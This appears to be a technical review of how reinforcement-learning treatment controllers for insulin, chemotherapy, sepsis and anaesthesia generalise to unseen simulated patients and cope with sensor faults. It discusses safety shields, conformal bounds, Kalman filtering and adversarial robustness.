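In a simulator, researchers can give a trained policy a new patient, let it treat that patient for days and count the hours that glucose is out of range. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight learning algorithms this way across three forms of diabetes care (type 1 with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one) and three age groups. They trained each policy on one virtual patient, then had it treat nine others of the same age group and diabetes type for seven simulated days. Every five minutes the policy could recommend an extra dose of insulin, a snack, both or neither. Any background insulin followed a preset rate.

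### Losses on unseen patients

All eight algorithms are forms of "safe RL", which looks for the highest expected reward among policies that keep an expected cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

The cost $c_t$ rises as glucose moves outside the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and it rises more for lows than for highs. The algorithms enforce a limit on this cost in different ways. PPO-Lag adds a penalty for the cost and increases the penalty for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. CPO allows only small updates that should keep the policy within the limit. PCPO first updates the policy to increase reward, then moves it back to the nearest policy within the limit. In every case the limit applies to the average outcome in the training patient.

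The results below are averages across diabetes types and age groups. The risk index is a standard score that weights low glucose readings more heavily than high ones. A reading of 50 mg/dL scores about 22, and one of 180 mg/dL scores about 8.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Change (points) | Risk index, training → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
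| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.4 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues set targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, and none met either on the unseen patients. A loss of ten percentage points in time in range means about 2.4 more hours a day out of range. PCPO is the exception only because it had already failed in training, so its results had little room to get worse.

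A likely cause is that the policies learned doses that suited one patient. The virtual children, for example, weigh between 24 and 46 kg and differ in how fast they absorb food and how strongly they respond to insulin. Overestimated values, a common problem in offline RL, are an unlikely cause because these policies were trained by interacting with a simulator.

Training on a single patient probably widens the gap, but Kwon and colleagues never trained a policy on several patients, so they could not measure by how much. They also compared different groups of patients, and the training patients may have been easier to control. A cleaner test would treat the same patient twice, once with a policy trained on that patient and once with a policy trained on others. Two studies discussed below did this, one with insulin and one with sepsis treatment.

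### A shield that forecasts each dose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a separate layer that checks the policy's proposals before they reach the patient. It relies on a forecasting model that holds a set of typical glucose curves, $G$. For each patient, the model looks at recent stretches of data, where the actual changes in glucose $y$ are known, and finds the mix of curves that fits them best:

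$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\lVert Gw-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term discourages extreme mixes. The model then uses the weights $w^*$ to forecast glucose up to two hours ahead, while the policy stays fixed.

What the shield does next depends on the current glucose:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it calls for rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 grams, and acts against all extra insulin. This rule needs no forecast.
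2. From 60 to 80 mg/dL, the forecast check is off and the policy decides. Kwon and colleagues found that small amounts of noise in this band made the shield overreact, with repeated and unnecessary calls for carbohydrate.
3. At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the few insulin doses that the policy rates as most likely, pairs each with every possible snack size, and forecasts glucose for each pair. It marks down any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

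A separate rule discourages all but the smallest doses when glucose is between 70 and 180, so some of the shield's benefit may come from this rule rather than from the forecasts.

The gap between 60 and 80 mg/dL looks alarming because more insulin would clearly endanger a person at 75 mg/dL and falling. The simulator hides part of the problem by rejecting every extra dose below 70 mg/dL, whatever the policy or the shield recommends. Between 70 and 80 mg/dL, only the cap on dose size applies. A real device would need its own version of both rules.

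The shield also lowers a dose's probability without blocking the dose. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the policy assigns 90% to a dangerous dose and 10% to giving no dose, a penalty of 5 divides the 90% by about 148, which leaves the dangerous dose at about 6% after rescaling. A penalty of 15 makes its probability negligible. But if every option fails the check, they all receive the same penalty, and the option that was originally most likely remains so.

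### What the shield gained

The shield raised average time in range in all three settings, although the gains varied widely between algorithms.

| Setting | Average gain over eight algorithms (points) | Largest gain | Smallest gain | Glucose variability rose with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 4.5 | PPO-Lag, 8.1 | CUP, −0.2 | none |
| Type 2, pump | 7.8 | PPO-Lag, 14.2 | PCPO, 2.0 | CUP, CRPO (slightly) |
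| Type 2, no pump | 4.4 | CRPO, 11.8 | TRPO-Lag, 0.7 | PPO-Lag, RCPO, TRPO-Lag |

Glucose variability (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose by 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points without a pump for the three algorithms named. Kwon and colleagues think the rescue carbohydrate is responsible, because it raises low glucose sharply. This fits their results for TRPO-Lag, where the rate of low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0% while the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%. The change is probably a net benefit for a patient, though a smoother controller would not have needed the rescue.

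The shield can only choose among the policy's own proposals, so it had almost no effect on PCPO's results in type 1 diabetes. Its benefit also depends on patients following its recommendations. With PPO-Lag, time in range under the shield was 84.4% when virtual patients accepted every recommendation, 81.9% when they accepted three in four, and 80.7% when they accepted half.

A simpler shield with fixed thresholds did worse on most measures. It blocked insulin and called for carbohydrate below 70 mg/dL, blocked insulin below 100 if glucose was falling, and forced a correction above 250 unless plenty of insulin was already active. In type 1 diabetes, it cut PPO-Lag's low events from 13.3% to 3.5%, slightly more than the forecasting shield did. But high events rose from 2.0% to 14.2%, and time in range fell from 78.7% to 73.2%, whereas the forecasting shield raised time in range to 85.8%. Unlike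 fixed rules based on current glucose, a forecast can also account for insulin that has not yet taken effect.

That advantage lasts only as long as the forecast is good.

### A safety theorem with a fragile assumption

Kwon and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if its forecasts are accurate enough. Let $BG_\tau(a)$ be the true glucose at time $\tau$ after action $a$, and let $\widehat{BG}_\tau(a)$ be the forecast. The theorem assumes that over the whole forecast horizon $H$, the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$:

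$$\Pr\left(\max_{\tau\in[t,t+H]}\big(\widehat{BG}_\tau(a)-BG_\tau(a)\big)\le\varepsilon\right)\ge1-\alpha$$

If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above $70+\varepsilon$, then true glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because true glucose cannot drop below 70 when the forecast stays at or above $70+\varepsilon$ and is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high.

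The shield's threshold of 80 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 10 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues chose this margin because it was about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. In a further test on unseen patients, the errors were much larger, even after the model had adapted to each patient. The mean absolute error was 30 mg/dL in children with type 1 diabetes, 16 in adolescents and 13 in adults. It exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type. Adapting the weights had reduced the errors by only 1% to 10%.

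A mean error of 30 mg/dL makes a 10 mg/dL margin hard to defend for those children, though it does not strictly disprove the assumption, since only overestimates count and the forecasts might mostly have been too low. Suppose the shield permits a dose because the forecast low point is 85 mg/dL, but the forecast is 30 mg/dL too high. The child's glucose then falls to 55 mg/dL. The theorem is still correct, but it does not apply here because its assumption does not hold.

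The theorem's 95% guarantee also requires forecasts to be as reliable for the doses the shield permits as for all the doses it checks. The theorem's assumption limits only how often forecasts fail across all checked doses, and a forecast that is too high makes a dose more likely to be permitted. If forecasts fail 5% of the time and the shield permits half of the doses it checks, up to 10% of the permitted doses could lead to a low.

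### Conformal prediction

Instead of assuming an error bound, a developer can estimate one from past errors by conformal prediction. The developer sets aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training, runs the forecaster on them, and records by how much each forecast overestimated glucose. After sorting these errors from smallest to largest, the developer takes the one at position

$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

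as the bound. With 99 calibration errors and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 95, so the 95th smallest error is the bound.

The reasoning does not depend on a model of the patient. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error is at least 95%. If that calibration error is 18 mg/dL and the forecast low point for a dose is 95 mg/dL, the true low point should be at least 77 mg/dL in 95% of cases. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the method cannot give a finite bound at the 95% level.

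The 95% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Kwon and colleagues' forecaster had a mean error of 13 mg/dL in adults with type 1 diabetes and 30 mg/dL in children, so a bound calibrated on the adults would often fail in the children. The conformal calculation would not detect this mismatch, though an OOD detector might flag some of the children. The 95% is also an average over all cases. If nine cases in ten are ordinary and the bound holds in 99% of them, it could hold in only 59% of the rest, perhaps the hours after exercise, and still reach 95% overall.

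In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Zhou built an insulin controller called TSODE around this method. Every three minutes, its learned policy picks a dose between 0 and 3 units, based on the current glucose and its trend, and adds insulin for scheduled meals. A neural network then forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes. To pass the safety check, the forecast's average, weighted towards the near future, must stay above a threshold, and its slope must not show glucose falling faster than a set limit. Both tests include the conformal margin. If the dose fails, the software searches for the largest smaller dose that passes, and gives no insulin if it finds none. Finally, it applies fixed limits on active insulin and on late-night doses.

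Two features weaken the check. The 30-minute forecast covers only the start of insulin's effect, which peaks one to two hours after delivery. The controller also skips the check when glucose is high and rising, which is when it is likely to give the most insulin. Liu and colleagues do not report how many calibration cases they used or what error level they chose, so readers cannot tell how strict the check was.

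TSODE trained on each virtual adult for 30 simulated days and was then tested for 14. Over six adults, time in range averaged 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for a PID controller and 75.9% for an MPC-based one. The abstract gives 87.9% for TSODE, which matches the average of the three adults whose individual results appear in the paper. Time below 70 mg/dL was 8.8% with TSODE, 21.8% with PID and 23.1% with the MPC-based controller. This is a large improvement, but 8.8% is still more than two hours a day. The PID controller also seems to have been a weak baseline, because its target was about 120 mg/dL but average glucose under it was 98.5.

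Liu and colleagues trained TSODE on adults 1 and 2 and tested it on adult 5. Time in range was 88.9%, with 3.8% of the time below 70. They compare this with 75.1% for PID, but that figure is for adult 1. On adult 5, PID reached 89.3%, with 10.0% of the time below 70. TSODE therefore reduced time below 70 on this patient but did not improve time in range.

The same results allow a cleaner comparison, which Kwon and colleagues' study lacks. When TSODE had trained on adult 5, time in range was 91.3% and time below 70 was 1.7%. Training on other people instead lowered time in range by 2.4 points and roughly doubled time below 70. This drop is much smaller than the ten points in Kwon and colleagues' tests, but it comes from a single patient, on whom the PID and MPC-based controllers also did better than on adults 1 and 2.

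### Chemotherapy: when one training patient was enough

An older study of cancer treatment found almost no loss on new patients. Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021), in *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*, trained a policy on one average virtual patient. They then tested it on 600 others, whose parameters they had changed at random by up to 15%, 20% or 25%, with 200 patients at each level. Each day of a 21-day course, the policy chose a dose $f$ between 0 and 1 after seeing the last ten daily measurements of bone marrow, which chemotherapy damages. The aim was to maximise

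$$J=\int_0^T\left[P(t)+Q(t)-\frac b2\big(1-f(t)\big)^2\right]dt$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the dividing and resting cells in the bone marrow, and $b$ sets how much the score rewards a larger dose.

Eastman and colleagues divided each score by the best achievable for that patient. The policy's average stayed within 1.2% of the best at all three levels, and its worst result was within 7.5%. A schedule optimal for the average patient did much worse when they applied it unchanged to the others, averaging 0.941 at the 15% level, 0.902 at 20% and 0.879 at 25%.

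Much of that difference comes from feedback. The learned policy could lower the dose when a patient's marrow fell faster than expected, but the fixed schedule could not react. For a fairer comparison, Eastman and colleagues worked out the best schedule for each of 1,000 further virtual patients at each level, then gave each test patient the dose from the virtual patient with the most similar marrow measurements. This method was slightly better than the learned policy at the 15% level, by 0.003 in the median score, and clearly worse at 20% and 25%.

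Several things could explain the contrast with insulin. A change of up to 25% in each parameter may be a milder shift than the differences between Kwon and colleagues' virtual patients. The marrow measurements were exact, and they tracked one of the quantities in the score. The score also has no term for the tumour, so the study shows that the policy balanced dose against marrow damage in new patients, but not how well it controlled their cancer.

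How researchers vary the patients matters as much as how many they test. A more recent chemotherapy study, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), checks robustness by lowering all of its model's parameters by 12% or raising them all by 18%. This test omits patients in whom one parameter is high and another is low, such as someone with a fast-growing tumour that responds poorly to the drug. Eastman and colleagues' random changes included such combinations.

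### Training on varied virtual patients

Training on many simulated patients is the obvious remedy for a policy that works for only one. The program draws a new set of patient parameters at the start of each simulated course of treatment, so the policy has to do well across the whole range.

Suppose the range includes an adult and a child like those in the previous section, whose glucose falls by 50 and 200 mg/dL per unit of insulin. Both are at 190, with a target of 110, so the adult needs 1.6 units and the child 0.4. A policy that receives only the current glucose has to give both the same dose. After training on this mixture, it will probably give about 0.4 units, because 1.6 could kill the child. The adult's glucose then drops by only 20. A policy that also receives earlier doses and readings can tell the two apart after the first 0.4 units, because the adult's glucose falls by 20 and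 the child's by 80. With insulin, though, that difference takes hours to become clear.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training on scheduling abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment kills the cells that respond to the drug and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. Pausing treatment at the right times lets the responsive cells recover and hold the resistant ones back. Each month the policy uses the full history of a blood marker for tumour size to decide whether to treat.

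The first policy trained on many virtual patients whose tumours differed in their starting mix of cells but shared the same two settings for growth and competition. For other policies, Xie and colleagues prepared 32 variants of those two settings and let them change from month to month during training. They framed this training as a game:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\sigma)$$

The policy $\pi$ is meant to keep the tumour under control for as long as possible. An opponent $\sigma$ picks harmful variants in a fixed share of the months, and the variant is random in the other months. The table gives the average number of months before the tumour grew to 20% above its original size, with a maximum of 65.

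| Tumour behaviour in the test | Policy trained on one setting | Policies trained on varied settings | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 50.4 | 48.1 to 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Random variant each month | 45.7 | 53.1 to 53.5 | 16.1 |
| Opponent picks every month | 17.5 | 25.1 (policy trained against the strongest opponent) | 12.7 |

The most informative result is in the second row, where the random variants were slightly easier on average than the original setting, as the improvement under continuous treatment shows. The policies with varied training also improved, but the policy trained on one setting lost almost five months. It was fitted so closely to that setting that even a mildly favourable change made it perform worse. When the tumour behaved exactly as expected, varied training gave a result about two months worse, which seems a small loss.

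Xie and colleagues also tested the policies on 32 variants that none of them had trained on, and the varied policies again did better at every strength of opponent. But these variants came from the same distribution as the training ones, so the test gives little evidence about tumours outside it.

The theory also assumes that the range of virtual patients contains the real ones. Under that assumption and suitable smoothness conditions, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one shrinks as the number of virtual patients $N$ grows. In this model, four numbers describe a patient, and the bound on the gap shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many patients. This may be practical because simulated patients are easy to generate.

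### When pooled training did worse

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used intensive care records to build 770 patient models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and held back 70 for testing. They compared three ways of training a policy: on the test patient's own model, on a model of a group of similar patients, and on a model of everyone in the training set.

When the policies acted at fixed intervals, the average organ-failure score (lower is better) was 6.4 with individual training, 7.2 with group training and 8.0 with pooled training. The individual policy achieved a better final score than the pooled policy in 91% of patients, and the group policy did better than the pooled policy in 71%. Individual training also did better in a smaller test on low blood pressure with ten held-out patients, keeping blood pressure at or above the safe minimum 78% of the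 time, compared with 53% for pooled training.

Each comparison uses the same patients throughout, so these losses cannot come from happening to test on harder cases. But no hospital could match the individual policy for a new patient, because that policy was trained on a model fitted to the patient's own record.

The pooled policy was also trained differently from Xie and colleagues' varied policies. Wang and colleagues combined the data from all the training patients into one model and trained the policy on that, in effect on one blended patient, whereas Xie and colleagues trained their policies on many different patients. Xie and colleagues' policies also used each patient's history, while the sepsis policies acted on the patient's current state. Both differences would make it harder for the pooled policy to adjust to an individual, so the two studies are compatible.

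Personal data did not help every method. Among policies that learned from fixed records, the group version of CQL, which lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar doses, did worse than the pooled version. Training only on similar patients leaves fewer examples, and the benefit may not make up for the lost data.

### What simulators leave out

Kwon and colleagues simulated every unseen patient with the same equations as the training patient, changing only the parameter values. They also tested each policy only within its own age group, so they never used a policy trained on an adult to treat a child.

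The simulator includes exercise, daily rhythms, mistakes in counting carbohydrate, and sensor readings with noise, drift and gaps. It models stress only as random fluctuation that soon returns to its average, whereas an infection or a course of steroids can push glucose in the same direction for days. A policy could handle the simulated fluctuations well and still give too little insulin throughout a week of flu.

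The simulated meals are also easier to handle than real ones. The policy and the shield's forecaster both receive the time and size of the next scheduled meal up to three hours ahead. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. Liu and colleagues' virtual adults ate the same four meals at the same times every day, in both training and testing.

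Simulators fitted to patient data are also limited by that data. Xie and colleagues fitted their cancer model to the records of 32 people, but it matched three of them poorly. In the sepsis study, the records show only what happened after the doses that clinicians chose. If a policy tries a very different dose, the simulator must extrapolate, which can reintroduce the error that affects value estimates in offline RL. Wang and colleagues build known physiology into their models to limit this error.

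The definition of progression can also determine the result. Xie and colleagues counted a tumour as progressing whenever it grew past the threshold. When they counted only growth during treatment, as some earlier work does, their learned policy and a crude rule that withheld the drug whenever the protocol allowed both reached 53.8 months. Under that definition, a policy that responded to the patient scored no better than one that ignored them.

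The most important limitation of the shield's test may be that its forecaster was trained on the same simulator that produced the test patients. The forecaster's errors of 8 to 30 mg/dL were measured on virtual people who, apart from random noise, follow the simulator's equations. Real people follow those equations only approximately, so a margin of 10 mg/dL would probably fail more often in a clinic than it did in simulation.

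## Simulation: controllers given faulty sensor readings

A simulator can also keep the patient the same and make only the sensor readings wrong. Emerson and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2022 on ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. They trained a separate policy for each patient on 208 days of records from a PID controller, then tested it on the same patient, so an unfamiliar patient cannot explain any drop in performance under a sensor fault. The policies set only the background insulin, and a fixed formula set the doses for meals.

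Before adding any faults, Emerson and colleagues compared the three offline methods with the PID controller. Time in range was 65.8% with BCQ, 65.3% with TD3-BC, 61.6% with PID and 56.2% with CQL. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.0% of the time with BCQ, compared with 0.2% with TD3-BC and 0.4% with PID. With an online RL policy, which learned by trial and error in the simulator, time in range was only 34.9%, and glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL in 13.3% of test runs. The online policy did poorly partly because they tested the final version from training, whereas earlier studies had kept the best version found during training.

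### Gaps, compression lows and wrong meal entries

TD3-BC had combined good control with few lows, so Emerson and colleagues used it for the tests with faults.

| Disturbance | Setting | Result for TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Missing readings | Gaps of up to 30 minutes, once or twice a day | Time in range fell by 7.3 points but stayed at least 2.8 points above PID |
| Compression lows | Readings up to 30 mg/dL too low for up to 30 minutes, once or twice a day | Time in range at least 5.9 points above PID |
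| Meal overestimates | Carbohydrate count too high by 20% or 40% on average | At 40%, time below 70 mg/dL was 0.6 points lower than with PID |
| Irregular meals | Meal times varying with a standard deviation of 30 or 60 minutes | Time in range at least 3.7 points above PID |

Time in range fell by 7.3 points even though at most an hour of readings was missing each day, about 4% of the time. The likely cause is that the software replaced each missing reading with the target of 144 mg/dL. This was meant to stop the PID controller that produced the training records from giving a large dose without data. The TD3-BC network could not distinguish these substitutes from real readings. Its input contains the current glucose and eight earlier values at half-hour steps, so a 30-minute gap leaves a false value in every input for the next four hours. Emerson and colleagues suggest labelling such readings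 as missing, which seems an easy improvement.

The compression-low result is harder to interpret. TD3-BC outperformed PID by less as compression lows became more frequent, but that difference does not show how much either controller's performance declined. PID may also be a weak baseline here, because its trend term reacts directly to a sudden drop in the readings.

The quality of the training records mattered more than any of these faults. When Emerson and colleagues trained TD3-BC on records from the 20th-best PID settings instead of the best, time in range fell by 13.2 points and time below 70 rose by 8.1 points. The policy still did better than the controller it had learned from.

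The simulated disturbances were at least as severe as real ones by some comparisons and milder by others. Emerson and colleagues cite compression errors of up to 25 mg/dL in patients, slightly less than the 30 mg/dL they simulated. They also cite a study in which about 82% of people overestimated the carbohydrate in common foods, with an average error of 40%, which matches their harshest meal test. But at a true glucose of 110 mg/dL, a reading 30 mg/dL too low is off by 27%, well short of the 40% that Blauw and colleagues count as a large error. The tests also included no gaps longer than half an hour, no drift and no falsely high readings, the most dangerous fault for an insulin controller.

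Wrong meal entries were fairly harmless. Time in range rose slightly for both controllers as the overestimates grew, because the extra insulin flattened the peaks after meals, though it also made lows more likely. A conventional MPC system in *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) coped well with lasting errors in the other direction. Virtual patients spent 87.0% of the time in range when the carbohydrate counts were always too low, and 87.7% when the background insulin setting was too low. Nearly all the remaining time was above range. Controllers can recover from these errors because the CGM still measures their effect on glucose, whereas an error in the CGM distorts the feedback that would normally correct the dose.

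### Teaching a controller about compression lows

People who wear a CGM often recognise a compression low when they look back at the trace. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a controller could use that knowledge. In its system, PAINT, users mark stretches of their past data as good or bad. PAINT trains a reward model on those marks and uses it to adjust a TD3-BC policy, while a penalty keeps the policy close to one trained only for safety. The study used three virtual patients, and simple formulas, rather than users, generated the marks.

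For compression lows, the formula rewarded larger insulin doses whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. After this training, insulin delivery following a compression low rose from 0.024 to 0.032 units a minute. The policy still cut insulin in response to the false fall, but by less. Glucose variability over the next eight hours dropped from 32.7% to 31.1%. The authors suspect the original policy was already compensating for much of the error, which would explain the small gain.

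The formula has a serious weakness because it gives the same reward when glucose is truly falling by more than 3 mg/dL a minute. Someone whose glucose is falling that fast during exercise should not receive a third more insulin. The extra insulin is modest, about 0.24 units over half an hour, and would lower glucose by 12 mg/dL in a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, but that person may already be heading for a low. A convincing test would have to include rapid true falls as well as false ones.

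### Noise in blood-pressure and anaesthesia controllers

In *Reinforcement learning for closed-loop regulation of cardiovascular system with vagus nerve stimulation*, Sarikhani, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied how noise affects different learning methods. Their simulated rat receives electrical pulses at three sites on the vagus nerve, which helps control the heart and blood vessels. The controller sets the strength and frequency of the pulses at each site to bring heart rate and blood pressure to chosen targets.

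They compared two deep RL algorithms, PPO and SAC, with PILCO. PPO and SAC train neural networks over about 50,000 and 100,000 heartbeats respectively, after which the networks can aim for any target in the normal range. PILCO fits a statistical model of how the body responds and uses it to plan its next actions. It needed only about 50 heartbeats to learn one target, and with clean readings it came closer to the targets than PPO or SAC did.

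The researchers then added random noise to both measurements in a healthy rat at rest. With a standard deviation of 2% or 5% of the highest values (5% is roughly 21 beats a minute and 9 mmHg), all three methods did about as well as without noise. At higher levels the reward, which depends on the distance from the targets, began to fall, and it fell most for PILCO. Sarikhani and colleagues think the noise distorts PILCO's model of the body, which leads to bad plans. This is plausible, since a model built from a few dozen heartbeats has little data to average out errors.

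So the best method on clean readings was not the best on very noisy ones, and a developer who compared them only on clean readings could choose badly. But the noise was present during training, so the experiment did not test how a policy trained on clean readings would cope if its sensor became noisy later. The errors also averaged zero, so the results do not apply to a blood-pressure sensor that reads 15 mmHg too high all day.

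*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025) describes learned models that set the doses of propofol and the opioid remifentanil. It presents their rapid dose changes in response to a fluctuating BIS as an advantage over human practice. Rapid changes help if the depth of anaesthesia is really changing, but they are a drawback if an artefact in the brain-wave signal caused the fluctuation.

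### Smoothing with a Kalman filter

A common way to limit such reactions is to filter the signal before the controller uses it. *Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* (2026) uses a Kalman filter with a conventional controller because BIS readings are very noisy and contain many artefacts.

A Kalman filter combines a model's prediction with the new reading and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. For a single quantity such as glucose, the update is

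$$\hat g = g^- + K\,(y-g^-),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $g^-$ is the predicted glucose, $y$ is the reading, $P$ is the variance of the prediction's error and $R$ is the variance of the sensor noise. Suppose the model predicts 120 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 6, and the sensor reads 100 with a standard deviation of 11. Then $K=36/(36+121)$, or about 0.23, and the estimate is $120+0.23\times(100-120)$, or about 115. The standard deviation of the new estimate is about 5.3, less than half that of the sensor.

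The same calculation slows the response to a true fall. Suppose the model predicts no change between readings, $K$ stays at 0.23, and glucose falls from a steady 120 mg/dL by 2 mg/dL a minute, with a reading every five minutes. After 25 minutes, true glucose is 70 mg/dL, but the estimate is still about 94, even if every reading is exact. At each step, the filter treats 77% of the gap between reading and prediction as noise, because its formula cannot distinguish a real change from an error. A model that includes insulin, meals and the current trend would predict part of the fall and reduce the delay, but following the trend more closely would also pass on more of its noise.

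Filtering does almost nothing against a lasting bias. If a sensor starts to read a constant 20 mg/dL too high, each reading moves the estimate 23% of the remaining distance towards the false level. After an hour, the estimate is about 19 mg/dL too high. The Kalman formula rests on the assumption that errors average out to zero, and a lasting bias does not. An engineer can add the bias to the model as another unknown, but the readings are the same whether the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high or the person's glucose is 20 mg/dL higher. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as a finger-stick test.

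Artefacts fall between the two. A single false reading moves the estimate by only 23% of the reading's error, so the filter works well against brief spikes. A compression low that reduces readings by 30 mg/dL for half an hour lowers the estimate by about 24 mg/dL, and the estimate takes time to recover after the pressure has gone.

A controller that filters sensor noise still needs a cautious dosing rule. In *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a conventional insulin controller with a Kalman filter on nine virtual adults. The simulated sensor's errors had a standard deviation of 11 mg/dL, and the adults ate twelve unannounced meals over three days. Time in range averaged 79.0%, but glucose was at or below 70 mg/dL for 19.7% of the time and at or below 50 mg/dL for 10.1%. Unannounced meals and pump errors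 contributed to these lows, so the figures do not isolate the effect of sensor noise. The final version of the controller subtracted still-active insulin from the dose and adjusted how freely the dose could change as glucose rose or fell. It reached 86.0% time in range with a low risk of hypoglycaemia.

### Training with noisy readings

Developers of learned controllers can also add errors to the simulated readings during training. The policy then learns doses that work on average for each noisy reading. Suppose true glucose in the simulator averages 140 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 40, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. If both follow a bell curve, a reading of 190 most likely comes from a true glucose of about 180, because high readings more often contain an upward error than a downward one. A policy trained on such readings would learn to give a slightly smaller dose at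 190 than one trained on exact values. If it also receives past readings, it can learn its own form of smoothing, with the same delay as any other filter.

Training with simulated sensor errors prepares the policy only for the errors included in training. A policy trained with random noise will not learn how to handle a sensor that always reads 20 mg/dL too high. A developer could give each simulated patient a different fixed offset, but a policy that sees only CGM readings could do little more than act cautiously, perhaps by aiming for a somewhat higher glucose level.

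Experiments on robots suggest that even the benefit against random noise is uncertain. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) trained policies to copy recorded actions, with and without added noise, then gave them wrong readings. Noise training appeared to protect the policies against a lasting error when their actions did not affect the next reading, but this protection disappeared in a closed loop, where they did. Under a large constant offset, noise training raised the success rate by 0 to 20 percentage points, on small samples.

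With random errors of 12 mm, the effect of noise training depended on the type of network. On one task, it raised the success rate of simple networks by 17 to 30 percentage points. Diffusion policies, which produce each action by gradually refining random numbers, gained nothing on that task and lost 12 to 72 points on another. A robot arm is a poor model of a patient, but the difference between open-loop and closed-loop results is a good reason to test a noise-trained insulin policy on patients whose glucose responds to its doses, rather than on recorded traces.

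### Training against the worst reading

Random noise rarely produces the most harmful error at the most harmful moment. A stricter test of robustness asks how badly a policy could do if every reading were wrong in the worst direction, within a set limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised this as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to the usual description of an RL problem: a set $B(s)$ of the readings that are possible when the true state is $s$. A function $\nu$ picks one reading from that set. The policy acts on $\nu(s)$, while the patient responds from the true state $s$. The worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ is

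$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\quad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$$

For a CGM, $B(s)$ might contain every reading within 20 mg/dL of true glucose. If true glucose is 75 mg/dL, the worst reading for an insulin controller would probably be 95, which hides an approaching low. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that the same framework can describe natural sensor noise, so the error doesn't have to be deliberate.

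Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem can lack a best policy, because protecting the patient in one state may mean doing worse in another. They also bound the loss. If $D$ is the largest change that any permitted error can cause in the policy's choice of action, as a difference in probability, then

$$\max_s\big(V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big)\le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

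where $V_\pi$ is the value with exact readings and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. The formula is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $D=0.01$, the bound is about 198 times $R_{\max}$, while the total reward can never vary by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. So even a policy that hardly reacts to errors gets almost no assurance from it.

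The formula does suggest what to train for: a policy whose actions change little when the reading changes a little. For a controller that outputs a single dose, a suitable penalty is

$$\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big|$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much steadiness counts against reward. Zhang and colleagues tested penalties of this kind on simulated walking robots. The table gives average rewards for ordinary PPO and for one version of PPO with the penalty. The last column gives the lowest average under any of five patterns of error, one random and four meant to do harm.

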